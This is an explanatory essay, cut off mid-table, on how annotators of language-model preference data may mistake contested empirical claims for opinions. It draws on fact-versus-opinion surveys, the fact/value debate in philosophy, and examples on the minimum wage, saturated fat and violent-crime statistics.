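# How annotators separate empirical questions from value questions in preference data

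## Preference data, and what makes a question empirical or evaluative

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers from a language model a person judged better. A language model is a program that can write because it has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Developers use preference data to steer a model towards the kind of answer people prefer. The people who make the judgements, paid or unpaid, are called annotators or raters.

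Much of what raters judge, such as clarity, rudeness and length, has little to do with truth. But some answers make claims about the world that the public or the experts dispute. The rater then has to decide, perhaps without noticing, whether to judge the claim as right or wrong or to treat it as a point of view that a good answer should leave room for. The recorded choice does not show which of these the rater did. Nobody seems to have published a study that asks preference annotators directly how they sort such claims. The nearest evidence includes surveys in which members of the public sort statements into fact and opinion, the rater instructions that some developers have released, and tests of the finished models.

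### From a choice to a trained model

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into four steps. First, annotators rank different answers to a prompt by some criterion, such as whether they are harmful. Second, if several annotators judged the same answers, the developer combines their judgements by a rule such as majority vote, which is called aggregation. Third, the developer uses the results to build a reward model, a second program that can score any answer, including answers no human has seen. Finally, the developer trains the language model further to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely.

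Real pipelines are more complicated. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an earlier stage, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference version of itself while it is trained to increase its reward. Companies also usually update the preference data and reward models more than once, so a habit common among raters has several chances to influence the model. Some methods train the language model directly on the choices, with no separate reward model, and others replace the rater with an AI grader, a language model that compares the answers.

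Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard set-up, in which a rater holds a conversation with the model, sees two possible replies and marks a preference on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties because it has an even number of points. Before training the reward model, the developers still reduced each mark to a binary signal of which reply won, discarding how strongly the rater felt. Raters usually don't record the reason for their choice, although some interfaces leave room for notes.

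Lambert also points out that the winning answer in a pair may make false factual claims, because it only has to beat the other answer, and both may be wrong.

### Statements of fact, statements of opinion, and the ground between

In *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues (2018) asked 5,035 American adults to classify news statements as factual or opinion. A statement was factual if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, and an opinion if it rested on the values and beliefs of whoever made it, so that evidence could not definitively settle it. This is a convenient test for sorting claims, and fact-checking organisations use much the same one to decide which claims they can check.

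A statement of fact need not be true, which confuses people because in everyday speech "that's a fact" means "that's true". Mitchell and colleagues tested several wordings to keep respondents from treating the question as a quiz. The final wording told respondents that a statement could count as factual even if they thought it was inaccurate, and as an opinion even if they agreed with it.

Mettler and Mondak, in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, describe a news outlet that finds an unemployment rate of 4.4% in an official document and prints 44% by mistake. The printed figure is wrong, but it is still a statement of fact, not an opinion. They also imagine a conversation in which one person says unemployment is 10.5%, another produces the official figure of 3.7%, and the first replies that they can agree to disagree. The first person is wrong about the number and also treats it as a matter of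 taste, which makes the error impossible to correct. A rater who reasoned the same way would see no reason to mark down an answer for getting the figure wrong.

A contested empirical claim is a statement of fact on which the public, the experts or both disagree. Their disagreement does not make it a matter of opinion. For example, Mettler and Mondak asked respondents about the claim that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old, which some of the public believe but geologists do not.

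Evidence alone cannot answer a value question, such as whether abortion should be legal, because the answer depends on what one cares about. Mixed questions have an empirical part and a value part. To judge whether unemployment is too high, one has to find out what the rate is and how it compares with the past, and also decide how much unemployment is tolerable. Mettler and Mondak class "the unemployment rate is too high" as an opinion, which seems fair for the sentence as a whole, and they worry that a voter who takes it for a fact will not bother to look up the rate. But a rater who treats the whole sentence as opinion may not look up the rate either.

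Some statements are hard to sort even for people who know the definitions, and the Pew team deliberately included two of these, which it labeled "borderline". One said that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism in the United States. The other said that voter fraud had "undermined" the results of American elections. *Overall, Americans identified more statements correctly than incorrectly* (Pew Research Center, 2018), a chapter of the same study, explains why both are borderline. The first predicts the effect of a policy whose results nobody yet knows, so evidence can support an argument about it but can't prove it either way. The second has plenty of related evidence, but "undermined" is too vague for anyone to show definitively whether fraud had that effect. Most respondents called both statements opinions.

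These problems are rather different, though, because rewriting can fix vagueness. If "undermined the results" becomes "changed the winner of at least one Senate race since 2000", a researcher knows what records to look for. A statement's verifiability is how clearly it specifies what evidence would check it, and experts can misjudge this. Pew's list of plainly factual items included the claim that the armed group ISIS lost "a significant portion" of its territory in Iraq and Syria in 2017. Mettler and Mondak reused the item as factual, but now consider it borderline because "significant" is subjective. They kept the original coding because ISIS had lost 95% of its territory by the end of that year, which is hard to call insignificant.

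Rewriting does not help with predictions. But people's values do not determine whether a prediction, such as one about tomorrow's temperature, is true, so the Pew team's demand for definitive proof seems too strict for separating facts from opinions. A sufficiently specific prediction is better treated as a factual statement whose deciding evidence is not yet available. Many of the economic questions people ask language models call for predictions, and a rater following Pew's reasoning could classify all of them as borderline between fact and opinion.

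### A question about the minimum wage

In a hypothetical comparison, the prompt is "Would a $15 federal minimum wage reduce employment?" Answer A says it probably would, cites an official estimate of about 1.3 million fewer people in work, and adds that the true figure could be close to zero or much higher. Answer B says it depends on one's point of view, since some people put workers' pay first and others care more about businesses' freedom to set wages.

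The question is still hypothetical. In November, *Map compares US states' minimum wage as changes proposed* (Hooson, 2026) reported that the federal minimum had been $7.25 an hour since 2009 and that a House bill would raise it to $25 by 2031 for larger employers.

Suppose a rater picks B. She may think that the effect of a minimum wage is a matter of opinion and that A is taking sides. She may accept that it is an empirical matter but believe that A has the number wrong. Or she may have no view about jobs and just like B's gentler tone. All three reasons produce the same record, B over A, so a reward model trained on that record cannot distinguish them. A vote for A is also ambiguous, because the rater may have checked the estimate or may just trust answers with numbers in them.

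Answer A's figures come from *The Effects on Employment and Family Income*, a 2019 report by the Congressional Budget Office, which supplies Congress with economic estimates. The report examined raising the minimum wage in steps, starting in 2020 and reaching $15 in 2025. In an average week of 2025, 1.3 million workers who would otherwise have a job would not have one, according to the median estimate. The agency estimated about a two-thirds chance that the loss would be between roughly zero and 3.7 million.

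The range is wide and economists disagree about much of it, but the question is still empirical. When CBO revisited the subject in 2021 after reviewing newer research, it estimated that a similar proposal would eliminate 1.4 million jobs, as Fortune (2021) reported. New evidence is a reason to revise an estimate like that, while a change in someone's feelings about employers is not. Answer B confuses uncertainty with viewpoint. A truthful answer could have been just as cautious by saying that studies conflict and that the loss might be anywhere from negligible to several million.

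The question needs somewhat more precise wording before evidence can answer it. "Cost jobs" suggests layoffs, but CBO's *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, an online calculator last updated in January 2024, counts everyone without work, including people who have stopped looking for it. The same average could describe a small group shut out of work indefinitely or a large group moving in and out of jobs at higher pay. The 2019 figures also describe a schedule that Congress never adopted, and as wages rise on their own, a $15 minimum constrains fewer employers and has a smaller effect on jobs. An answer A that presented 1.3 million as a forecast for an increase enacted now would therefore be out of date. It would still be the right kind of answer, and a rater's preference for it could show little more than that.

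Evidence cannot settle whether the rise would be worth it. In the 2019 analysis, 17 million workers would get higher pay, 1.3 million jobs would be lost, and the number of people in poverty would fall by a net 1.3 million. Families below the poverty line would gain about $8 billion in income, and families above it would lose about $16 billion. Someone who knew these numbers were exact would still have to decide how much one person's lost job counts against a raise for a dozen others. Answer B would be a reasonable start on that question, which people often have in mind when they argue about the minimum wage, but it isn't the question in the prompt. The two questions are closely related, and one of the statements Mitchell and colleagues classed as opinions called a $15 minimum "essential for the health of the U.S. economy".

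### The objection that facts and values are entangled

Some philosophers would say it is a mistake to sort questions into empirical and evaluative ones. Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues that ordinary words can describe and evaluate at the same time. His main example is "cruel". Calling a child's teacher very cruel criticises him, and one cannot then call him a good man without some explanation. Yet a historian who writes that a king's cruelties provoked a rebellion can be reporting a cause. Philosophers call such words thick ethical concepts. Putnam says that "crime" also both describes and evaluates, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to treat claims about crime as purely factual.

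One way to defend the separation of fact and value is to split "cruel" into a factual part, something like "causes deep suffering", and an attitude, "and that is wrong". Putnam attributes this view to the moral philosopher R. M. Hare and rejects it because he thinks a person who had never shared the ethical outlook behind the word could not have learned to use it. His objection has some force. A surgeon operating before anaesthesia caused deep suffering but was not cruel, and it is hard to explain why without bringing in an evaluation.

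A separate argument, best known from a 1953 paper by the philosopher Richard Rudner, concerns how much evidence is enough. *Inductive Risk* sets out his formulation beside a later one. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We ask for more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than we would about something harmless. So accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgement, even when the hypothesis is purely about chemistry. In 2009, Heather Douglas advised scientists, on this basis, to weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and set the burden of proof to match.

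This affects raters fairly directly. A rater who dreads unemployment may accept "it would cost jobs" on evidence that a rater more troubled by low pay finds too thin, even if neither thinks it is a matter of opinion. An answer can reduce the influence of such concerns by reporting how likely various outcomes are and leaving the verdict to the reader, as CBO's two-thirds range does. Some influence remains, because somebody had to decide that the range was sound enough to publish.

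The reply to the objection comes largely from Putnam himself, who took it from the American pragmatist John Dewey. Putnam rejects the dichotomy, the idea that every meaningful judgement must be either factual or evaluative and that it matters greatly which, but he accepts distinguishing facts from values for a particular purpose. Ordinary distinctions apply only within a certain range, so we should expect some cases to fall outside it. The essay review *The Last Collapse?* (2022) also describes the book as an attack on an inflated dichotomy.

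A modest distinction like this is enough for annotation. A developer needs to know when a rater's disagreement with an answer is a preference worth learning from and when it is a factual error. For many claims, the developer can tell which it is without settling the philosophy, classifying "cruel", or classifying every sentence a model might write. Two people can accept every number in CBO's table and still disagree about whether to raise the minimum wage, without either being mistaken. But if they disagree about how many people would be out of work in a given year under a given schedule, at least one of them is wrong.

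## How people sort statements into fact and opinion

Survey researchers have found that many people are poor at telling statements of fact from statements of opinion. This matters for preference data because raters have to use their own idea of a factual claim when their instructions don't define one.

### Scores not far above guessing

Mitchell and colleagues asked respondents to classify five factual statements and five opinions as one or the other. A majority classified at least three out of five correctly in each set, and roughly a quarter got most or all of them wrong. Guessing would get half right on average, so three out of five is only slightly better than chance. People who knew about politics and followed it regularly did better. Of that group, 36% got all five factual statements right, compared with 17% of people with low political awareness.

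In March 2019, Mettler and Mondak gave the same ten statements, plus two new ones, to 2,500 Americans through the polling company YouGov. The average respondent classified 59.9% of the twelve correctly, and only about one in twenty got them all right. Six or fewer correct answers is no better than chance, and 45.7% of respondents scored in that range. If all 2,500 had tossed coins, about 61% would have done so, which means the sample as a whole knew something about the distinction.

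Europeans seem to find the task at least as hard. In July 2019, 6,643 people in ten European Union countries classified six statements about the EU, using nearly the same question as Pew. They averaged 3.4 correct answers, when guessing would produce three. About 58% mistook for a factual statement the opinion that climate change is one of the biggest challenges for the EU. Only 27% made that mistake about the opinion that an EU-wide minimum wage of €10.50 an hour is essential for the economy. Perhaps statements about climate change sound scientific even when they are opinions.

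Europeans who trusted the news media tended to call more statements factual, including opinions, and so did people with a strong interest in EU politics. Both groups therefore tended to be better at recognising factual statements and worse at recognising opinions. A single accuracy score doesn't show such tendencies, because two raters can both get two thirds of a test right while one mostly mistakes opinions for factual statements and the other mostly does the reverse. On a disputed topic, those two raters may want quite different answers from a language model.

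### Accepted claims become facts, rejected claims become opinions

After people classified each statement, Pew asked those who had called it factual whether it was accurate, and those who had called it an opinion whether they agreed with it. Mitchell and colleagues found that people who called a statement factual nearly always called it accurate too. One factual statement was that American health care costs per person are the highest in the developed world, and 91% of those who classified it correctly thought it was accurate. Likewise, 92% of those who wrongly called "Democracy is the greatest form of government" factual said it was accurate.

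"Opinion" was a more mixed label. People who correctly recognised an opinion might agree or disagree with it. But for four of the five factual statements, most people who called the statement an opinion disagreed with it. One of the four was that Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public pension and health programmes, make up the largest portion of the federal budget. Of the people who called this an opinion, 82% disagreed with it.

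These percentages show what people believed about a statement, given how they labeled it. For raters, we need the reverse, which is how they label a claim they reject. We can roughly calculate this for the budget statement. In the Pew survey, 57% called it factual, and of those, 62% thought it accurate and 37% inaccurate. If nearly everyone else called it an opinion, then a little over 80% of the people who accepted the claim called it factual, compared with fewer than 40% of those who rejected it. Most people who rejected the claim therefore called it an opinion, though a fair number called it factual and wrong.

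The order of the questions is a problem for this evidence, because someone who has just called a statement factual may feel it would be odd to then call it inaccurate. The differences between the parties point the same way, though, and do not depend on the follow-up question. Pew Research Center's *Republicans and Democrats more likely to classify a news statement as factual* (2018) gives the share of each party that classified each statement correctly. The table shows the eight statements that leaned towards one side.

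| Statement (shortened) | Correct label | Leans | Democrats correct | Republicans correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama was born in the United States | Factual | Left | 89% | 63% |
| Immigrants in the US illegally have some constitutional rights | Factual | Left | 65% | 43% |
| Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid are the largest part of the budget | Factual | Right | 54% | 63% |
| ISIS lost a significant portion of its territory in 2017 | Factual | Right | 66% | 72% |
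| A $15 minimum wage is essential for the economy | Opinion | Left | 62% | 83% |
| Abortion should be legal in most cases | Opinion | Left | 74% | 87% |
| Illegal immigrants are a very big problem | Opinion | Right | 81% | 49% |
| Government is almost always wasteful | Opinion | Right | 75% | 67% |

In every row, the party that likes the statement is more likely to call it factual. Democrats therefore look better on the first two rows and worse on the minimum wage statement, which 37% of them called factual. The table doesn't show which party is better at telling fact from opinion, because a different choice of statements would have favored the other party.

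The Pew test may also make people look more competent than they are, because all five factual statements were true. A well-informed respondent who ignored the definitions and called a statement factual whenever he believed it would have got all five right. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* about the study, its director of journalism research, Amy Mitchell, explains that including false statements would have brought the survey too close to a knowledge test.

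Mettler and Mondak included one false statement, the young-Earth claim. Only 26% of respondents called it a statement of fact, the lowest share among the twelve items. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many of the other respondents thought people who say this are wrong but entitled to their opinion.

What schools teach may be a simpler explanation. Mettler and Mondak begin with a lesson they approve of, from the television comedy *Abbott Elementary*, which defines a fact as a thing "known or proved to be true" and an opinion as a personal judgment, thought or belief. Yet a pupil who had learned these definitions would have to class the claim that the Earth is young as an opinion, since nobody has proved it true and some people believe it. Weddle was already criticising classroom exercises in the 1980s for treating fact versus opinion as fact versus falsehood. Some of the 26% may also have called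 the claim a fact because they believed it, in which case even the correct answers show less understanding than they seem to.

One false statement is weak evidence, and this one may be an extreme case because it concerns religion. Still, it comes closest to what a developer cares about, which is how raters treat an answer that contains an error.

### Which errors education removes

Mettler and Mondak also worked out how much of the error came from partisanship. They chose the statements so that three factual ones and three opinions suited each party. Someone who classified all twelve correctly would favour neither side. A perfect partisan, who called everything that suited her party a fact and everything else an opinion, would get six right.

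Each respondent's accuracy score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by twelve, with a floor of zero. If *c* is the number correct,

accuracy = max(0, (2*c* − 12)/12).

A respondent who sorts nine of the twelve statements correctly scores 0.5 for accuracy, and one who sorts six correctly scores 0. The score for partisan error counts answers that favour the respondent's own party. It also starts to rise at the seventh such answer, and it reaches 1 when all twelve answers favour that party. Subtracting both scores from 1 gives "unbiased error", which is error from any cause except partisanship. If the partisan score rises in the same steps as the accuracy score, a Democrat with eight correct answers and eight answers that favour the Democrats scores a third on each of the three measures.

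Accuracy averaged 26.9%, partisan error 28.5% and unbiased error 44.6%. Pure guessing would produce about 11% accuracy and 11% partisan error, so guessing alone does not explain either of these two rates, which are about equal.

Education, knowledge of civics, knowledge of current events and general cognitive ability mostly reduce unbiased error. They make little difference to partisan error, which even rises slightly with the two kinds of political knowledge. Partisan error also rises with affective polarisation, which Mettler and Mondak measured as the gap between how warmly a person feels towards leading politicians of her own party and those of the other. This effect was stronger among Republicans, and polarisation reduced accuracy only among them.

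A developer who recruits graduates or screens applicants with a general test should therefore expect random sorting to decrease and political sorting to stay about the same. Political sorting is different from partisan bias in judging whether a claim is true, although the same person will often show both.

Mettler and Mondak think most unbiased error is guesswork, but they acknowledge that some may not be. Someone who called all twelve statements opinions would get six right, favour neither party and score 100% on unbiased error. These scores cannot distinguish that habit from random guessing, and the habit would matter a great deal in a rater.

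### Whether people mean what they say

Partisans who call an unwelcome fact an opinion on a survey may know it is a fact but answer insincerely to signal support for their own side, which is called expressive responding. *Less Partisan but No More Competent* (Graham and Yair, 2025) tested how much of the gap between the parties in how they sort statements is explained by expressive responding.

They compare the problem to rating a restaurant with excellent food and abysmal service. A customer asked to rate only the food may mark it down because of the service. The food rating is more reliable if the customer is asked about the service first. Similarly, a respondent who can only answer "fact" or "opinion" may use that answer to say what he thinks of the statement.

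Graham and Yair ran two online experiments in the United States in 2021 and two in Israel in 2022, with a total of 10,614 respondents. The control groups only classified statements as fact or opinion. The treatment groups first said whether they agreed with a statement, or whether it was accurate, and then classified it. The gap between political opponents' classifications was smaller in the treatment groups in all four experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in three. Graham and Yair estimate that expressive responding inflates the gap by about 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel. At the US rate, a sincere difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 15 or 16 in an ordinary survey.

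Graham and Yair were surprised that the extra question did not make people significantly more accurate. They think it removed two kinds of insincere answer that had opposite effects on the score.

They call the first possibility "hidden knowledge." Suppose a Republican knows that records can settle where Obama was born, but picks "opinion" to dismiss the claim. Once the survey lets him say that the claim is inaccurate, he can express his disagreement that way and classify the claim as factual, which raises his score.

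Hidden ignorance has the opposite effect. Suppose an opponent of abortion has no idea how to classify "Abortion should be legal in most cases". She picks "opinion" to dismiss the statement, which happens to be correct. Once she has had a chance to say that she disagrees, she can only guess, and she will often be wrong, so her score falls. Both changes bring the two parties closer together, while their effects on accuracy roughly cancel out. In Israel, accuracy sometimes fell.

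In an exploratory analysis of the same experiments, asking people first whether they agreed with a statement did more to help them recognise opinions, while asking first about its accuracy did more to help them recognise factual statements. So the benefit may not come only from letting people vent. The first question may also have to match what they want to say, or it may clarify the second question.

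Researchers disagree about how common expressive responding is. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), argue that the evidence for it on divisive political questions is limited and ambiguous. They point out that, under the usual definition, a respondent must both want to support her side and misreport what she privately believes. Many people support their side by saying things they sincerely think are true, which meets only the first condition.

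Much of the evidence comes from paying people for correct answers about politics and the economy, on the theory that payment discourages partisan cheerleading, in which people give answers that favor their party instead of the ones they believe. In one of the experiments by Bullock and colleagues that Malka and Adelman review, a chance to win a gift certificate cut the average partisan gap from 11.8% of the scale to 5.3%. Appealing for accuracy without payment had no significant effect. In a study by Prior, Sood and Khanna, payment reduced partisan bias from 9.9% to 3.8%, and an appeal for accuracy worked as well as payment. But when the questions mentioned that the economic conditions were those under President George W. Bush, neither had an effect. Malka and Adelman object that the gaps were small even without these incentives, because few of the questions concerned issues that partisans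 seriously dispute.

Later work has not settled the matter. Across 44 American studies of partisan beliefs, treatments meant to reduce expressive responding shrank the difference between the parties by about a quarter on average. People paid for correct answers can often look them up, so in a test after Donald Trump's election win, Graham offered some respondents $2 for correctly guessing economic figures that nobody had published yet. Insincerity did not account for the partisan views, according to the headline of PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. Most plausibly, expressive responding is real and usually moderate, and its size depends heavily on the topic. Graham and Yair's American estimate is on the high side, and it concerns sorting statements, where the labels "fact" and "opinion" make it unusually easy to praise or dismiss a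 claim.

A rater's sincerity matters less to a developer than to a political scientist, since an insincere vote goes into the training data like any other. But it does affect the remedy, because a better form may be enough for a rater who is venting, while a confused rater needs to learn the definitions.

Malka and Adelman's second argument, which is more troubling for form designers, is that partisans often treat factual beliefs as interchangeable supports for a political commitment. They think that someone who can no longer comfortably defend one belief will adopt another that supports the same commitment. If they are right, a rater who has to concede that an unwelcome claim is well supported could still mark the answer down as one-sided or for its tone. The rater could also call the whole question a matter of values, which is an attractive position because no further evidence can undermine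 it.

### Asking whether both people could be right

Psychologists who study moral beliefs use a measure that depends less on the word "opinion". They tell a participant that another person disagrees with her and ask whether one of them must be mistaken. If she says yes, she is treating the question as having a right answer.

In the first experiment in *The psychology of meta-ethics* (Goodwin and Darley, 2008), 50 Princeton undergraduates read 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. They rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 6 and labeled it true, false or an opinion. The experimenter then picked five statements that the student felt strongly about and said that someone else had disagreed with her about each one. The student could reply that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was, that she might be mistaken herself, or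 "other".

Goodwin and Darley combined the two stages into a score from 1 to 3. A student scored 3 if she called her belief true and the other person mistaken, and 1 if she called it an opinion and thought that neither of them had to be mistaken. Mixed answers scored 2. In a second experiment, they dropped the true, false and opinion labels and asked 76 people more plainly whether there can be a correct answer as to whether the statement is true.

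| Kind of statement | Average score, first experiment | Average score, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethical | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

On this measure, people treated ethical statements almost like facts. However, the averages come from statements each student felt strongly about, and responses to individual statements varied enormously. In the first experiment, 68% said it was true that opening fire on a crowd is wrong. Only 2% said "true" about a statement that certain stem cell research is permissible, and 94% called it an opinion, even though average agreement with it was 4.58 out of 6. Students responded similarly to statements about abortion and assisted death, which, like stem cell research, are topics Americans argue about in public.

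The list also included a contested empirical claim, that humans evolved from earlier primates. In the first experiment, 28% called it an opinion, although only 4% called it false. By comparison, 98% said it was true that Boston is further north than Los Angeles. Since "false" was an available answer, most of those who called evolution an opinion were not just using the word to mean "false". They may have been unsure, or thought that a subject people disagree about so much must be a matter of opinion.

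The plainer wording produced a lower figure, with 17% of people in the second experiment saying there could be no correct answer about evolution. The two experiments involved different people, so the wording may not explain all of the difference. But a second result also suggests that "opinion" is a poor word to use in a questionnaire. In the first experiment, 17 out of 100 responses about ethical statements combined "this is an opinion" with "the other person is surely mistaken". With the plainer question, only 4 out of 152 responses had the equivalent combination. So a rater who calls something an opinion may still think that people who hold the opposite view are wrong.

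Goodwin and Darley returned to the effect of disagreement in 2012, reporting in *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others* that people treat a moral belief as more objective when they think more people share it. When people treated a belief as more objective, they also tended to be less open to anyone who disagreed and to think less of that person's morals.

If everyone who looks into a question reaches the same answer, that is a reason to think the question has a correct answer. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols report experiments in which people used consensus this way to infer that a moral claim was true for everyone. Participants who rejected a single universal truth still regarded highly unusual positions as mistaken.

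Participants in these two papers did not judge economic claims, so applying the results to contested empirical claims is an extrapolation. If it holds, raters who take disagreement as a sign that there is no fact to find will misclassify contested empirical claims, the ones they most need to classify correctly.

The disagreement question can also mislead, because people who answer "you could both be right" may just mean "I can't tell which of you is right." Heiphetz and Young (2016) describe earlier studies of children that included factual claims about things the children did not know, such as why a particular dog was not eating. Younger children more often said that only one person could be right. Older children more readily accepted disagreement, even though there was presumably a factual answer and one explanation could be wrong. The older children may have been polite or modest about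 what they knew, neither of which implies that the matter is subjective.

People can also decide that the two sides are talking about different things. Goodwin and Darley excluded seven of 102 responses for this reason, including one from a student who had pictured terrorists firing on a crowd and supposed that the other person had pictured police officers chasing a criminal. Two people who disagree over a phrase as loose as "costs jobs" could easily both be right, because each may mean something different by it.

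Finally, *Exploring Metaethical Commitments* reports that people's judgements vary with the moral claim and with how researchers ask about it, and in particular with whether the two people who disagree are similar. Moss et al. (2025) likewise describe people as pluralists, who treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative, depending on the issue and its context. A questionnaire for raters would work better if it described a specific disagreement, fixed the terms and the time period, and offered "one of them is wrong, but I don't know which" as an answer.

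### From survey respondents to paid annotators

The percentages from these surveys should not be applied to people rating language models, because the tasks and the material differ too much. Survey respondents judged single sentences and had to pick a label. An annotator usually compares two long answers, in which a disputed claim may take up one line, and she may never consciously label it. The survey statements were mostly about American politics, and researchers had picked them for being politically charged, whereas annotators see a lot of cooking and computer code.

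Trained annotators with written definitions could sort statements more accurately than people answering a poll. A 15-minute online exercise with examples and explanations made people in Argentina significantly better at spotting checkable claims, and an employer can train annotators for much longer. Annotators still need the definitions, though. When Pew Research Center tested early versions of its question without explaining the terms, a number of respondents wrote comments that showed they were confused. The version that worked best explained the terms in the instructions and again in the answer options. A guideline that tells raters to check "factual accuracy" without defining it resembles the early versions.

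Raters' motives also differ from those of survey respondents, but it is hard to say whether this makes them more or less likely to answer in order to show support for a party. A rater who wants to keep the job and expects someone to check her work has less to gain from doing so than an anonymous respondent does. But a survey answer is only averaged with others, while a rater may believe that her votes influence what a chatbot tells millions of people, which could make showing support more attractive.

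The tendency to sort by belief seems most likely to carry over, because it appears in both the United States and Europe and because education does so little to remove its partisan part. Its effect on the votes can be hard to see. Suppose the question about the $15 minimum wage has a third answer, C, which says that the rise would cause no job losses, and suppose a rater believes C. If she sorts by belief, she sees A's job-loss estimate as an opinion and C's denial as a fact. She votes for the noncommittal answer, B, over A because A takes sides, and for C over B because C is informative. Another rater also believes C but understands that evidence could check both A's claim and C's. She votes the same way, but because she thinks A is wrong and C is right. The difference between the raters can show in their votes only if somebody gives them good evidence for job losses. The second rater then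 has a reason to change both votes, while the first can still say that A is just one point of view.

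## Contested claims about nutrition, crime and the economy

Evidence can change a rater's vote only if it exists and the rater understands what it measures. In the United States, police records and a national survey of victims both showed a fall in serious violent crime in 2025, yet about half of Americans thought crime was rising. Specialists still disagree about saturated fat and the minimum wage. A rater who sees these topics in a model's answer needs to treat claims about the crime trend differently from claims about the other two.

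### Saturated fat and heart disease

Butter, cheese, red meat and coconut oil are high in saturated fat. In *Why dietary guidelines should keep saturated fat limits*, the advocacy group CSPI makes the usual argument against it, which is that saturated fat raises LDL cholesterol, while polyunsaturated fat lowers it, and that lowering LDL cholesterol reduces the risk of heart disease. Nutrition researchers broadly accept both claims. They disagree more about whether people who cut down on saturated fat have fewer heart attacks and live longer.

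Whether cutting saturated fat helps depends partly on which outcome one counts. *Foods to Prevent Cardiometabolic Disease* describes a 2015 Cochrane review that pooled 15 randomised trials. Reducing saturated fat cut cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, by 17% (95% confidence interval 4% to 28%), so about eight people would have an event for every ten who otherwise would. The review found no significant effect on deaths from cardiovascular disease or from all causes. That is only weak evidence that no such effect exists, because deaths are rarer than events and a trial needs more people to detect a change in them. An answer saying that cutting saturated fat prevents heart trouble and one saying that nobody has shown it saves lives could both cite this review.

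What people eat in place of saturated fat also matters. Replacing butter with sunflower oil is a different change from replacing it with white bread, and a study that averages the two may find little effect. *Revisiting the Evidence Underlying Dietary Recommendations on Saturated Fats and Cardiovascular Disease* covers 32 reviews published between 2001 and 2025. Most found no significant relationship between saturated fat and cardiovascular disease, but six reviews that modelled observational data suggested that saturated fat was harmful compared with polyunsaturated fat. Counting reviews can also mislead, since different reviews often pool the same trials.

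Some of the dispute over saturated fat is about methods. Yamada, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Saturated Fat Restriction for Cardiovascular Disease Prevention*, object that the advice to limit it comes mainly from observational studies, and they included only randomised trials in their own review. They also left out changes seen only on heart tracings or artery scans, because doctors could interpret these arbitrarily. Researchers can reasonably disagree about such choices, but they are still disagreeing about how to find out what saturated fat does.

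Official advice adds a more basic source of confusion. The *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*, published in January 2026, keep the long-standing limit of 10% of daily calories from saturated fat. At 2,000 calories a day, that is about 22 grams, roughly what is in three tablespoons of butter. The guidelines also list butter and beef tallow as cooking options, and call for more research on which fats best support long-term health. When the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., presented them, he said, "We are ending the war on saturated fats", as Food Tank's *New dietary guidelines focus on reducing processed foods and promoting whole foods* (2026) reported.

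Critics mostly objected that the advice about foods didn't match the limit. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030* points out that the new food pyramid gives prominence to steak, full-fat milk and butter, so a reader might assume the limit had been dropped. According to Stanford Medicine's *2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines*, anyone who followed the food advice would struggle to stay under the limit. The American College of Cardiology's *How Do the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines For Americans Measure Up* (2026) calls some of the recommendations on fats "not evidence based".

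A rater who remembers Kennedy's remark might therefore mark down an answer that correctly gives the limit as 10%. Nobody who has read the document disputes that figure, though experts dispute how much good the limit does. The value questions are how much risk people will accept for food they enjoy and how sure a government must be before it advises everyone. CSPI reports that more than 80% of Americans exceed the limit, but this is weak evidence of what they believe, because many people eat butter knowing that their doctor disapproves.

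Conflicting advice can make people discount nutrition science generally. In a 2014 study of American survey data, the health communication researcher Rebekah Nagler found that people who had seen more contradictory news about foods such as wine, fish and coffee were more confused about nutrition. Confused people were more likely to distrust nutrition advice and the scientists behind it, a reaction researchers call backlash. Confusion and backlash were both associated with weaker intentions to exercise or eat fruit and vegetables, even though the contradictory news had been about other topics.

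British research is similar, but its results varied by the source of the information. Vijaykumar, McNeill and Simpson (2021), in *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash among consumers*, surveyed 676 adults, nearly 40% of whom had come across some or a lot of conflicting nutrition information. Conflicting information on television and in online news was associated with more confusion. When it came from health professionals it was associated with more backlash, and when it came from social media and health websites, with less. Perhaps people expect websites to disagree but feel let down when doctors do. These surveys questioned people only once, so they cannot rule out that people who already distrusted experts noticed more contradictions. In the focus groups in *Why would I need more?*, however, participants blamed the changing advice. A 75-year-old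 woman complained of hearing that a food was good, and then "a year later, this is going to kill you".

Raters who generally distrust nutrition advice may see no difference between an answer that reports the trials accurately and one that says everyone should eat what suits them. The research did not test this, but it would be a natural result of their distrust.

### Whether violent crime has risen

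"Violent crime is up" sounds easier to check, because the US Department of Justice publishes two national measures. The FBI compiles crimes recorded by the police. The National Crime Victimization Survey asks a sample of people aged 12 or over about crimes against them, whether or not they reported them to the police. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) presents both measures. It excludes simple assault, which involves neither a weapon nor serious injury, to make them more comparable. The table gives rates per 1,000 people for four of those years.

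| Year | Victim survey, all serious violence | Victim survey, incidents reported to police | Police records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2021 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
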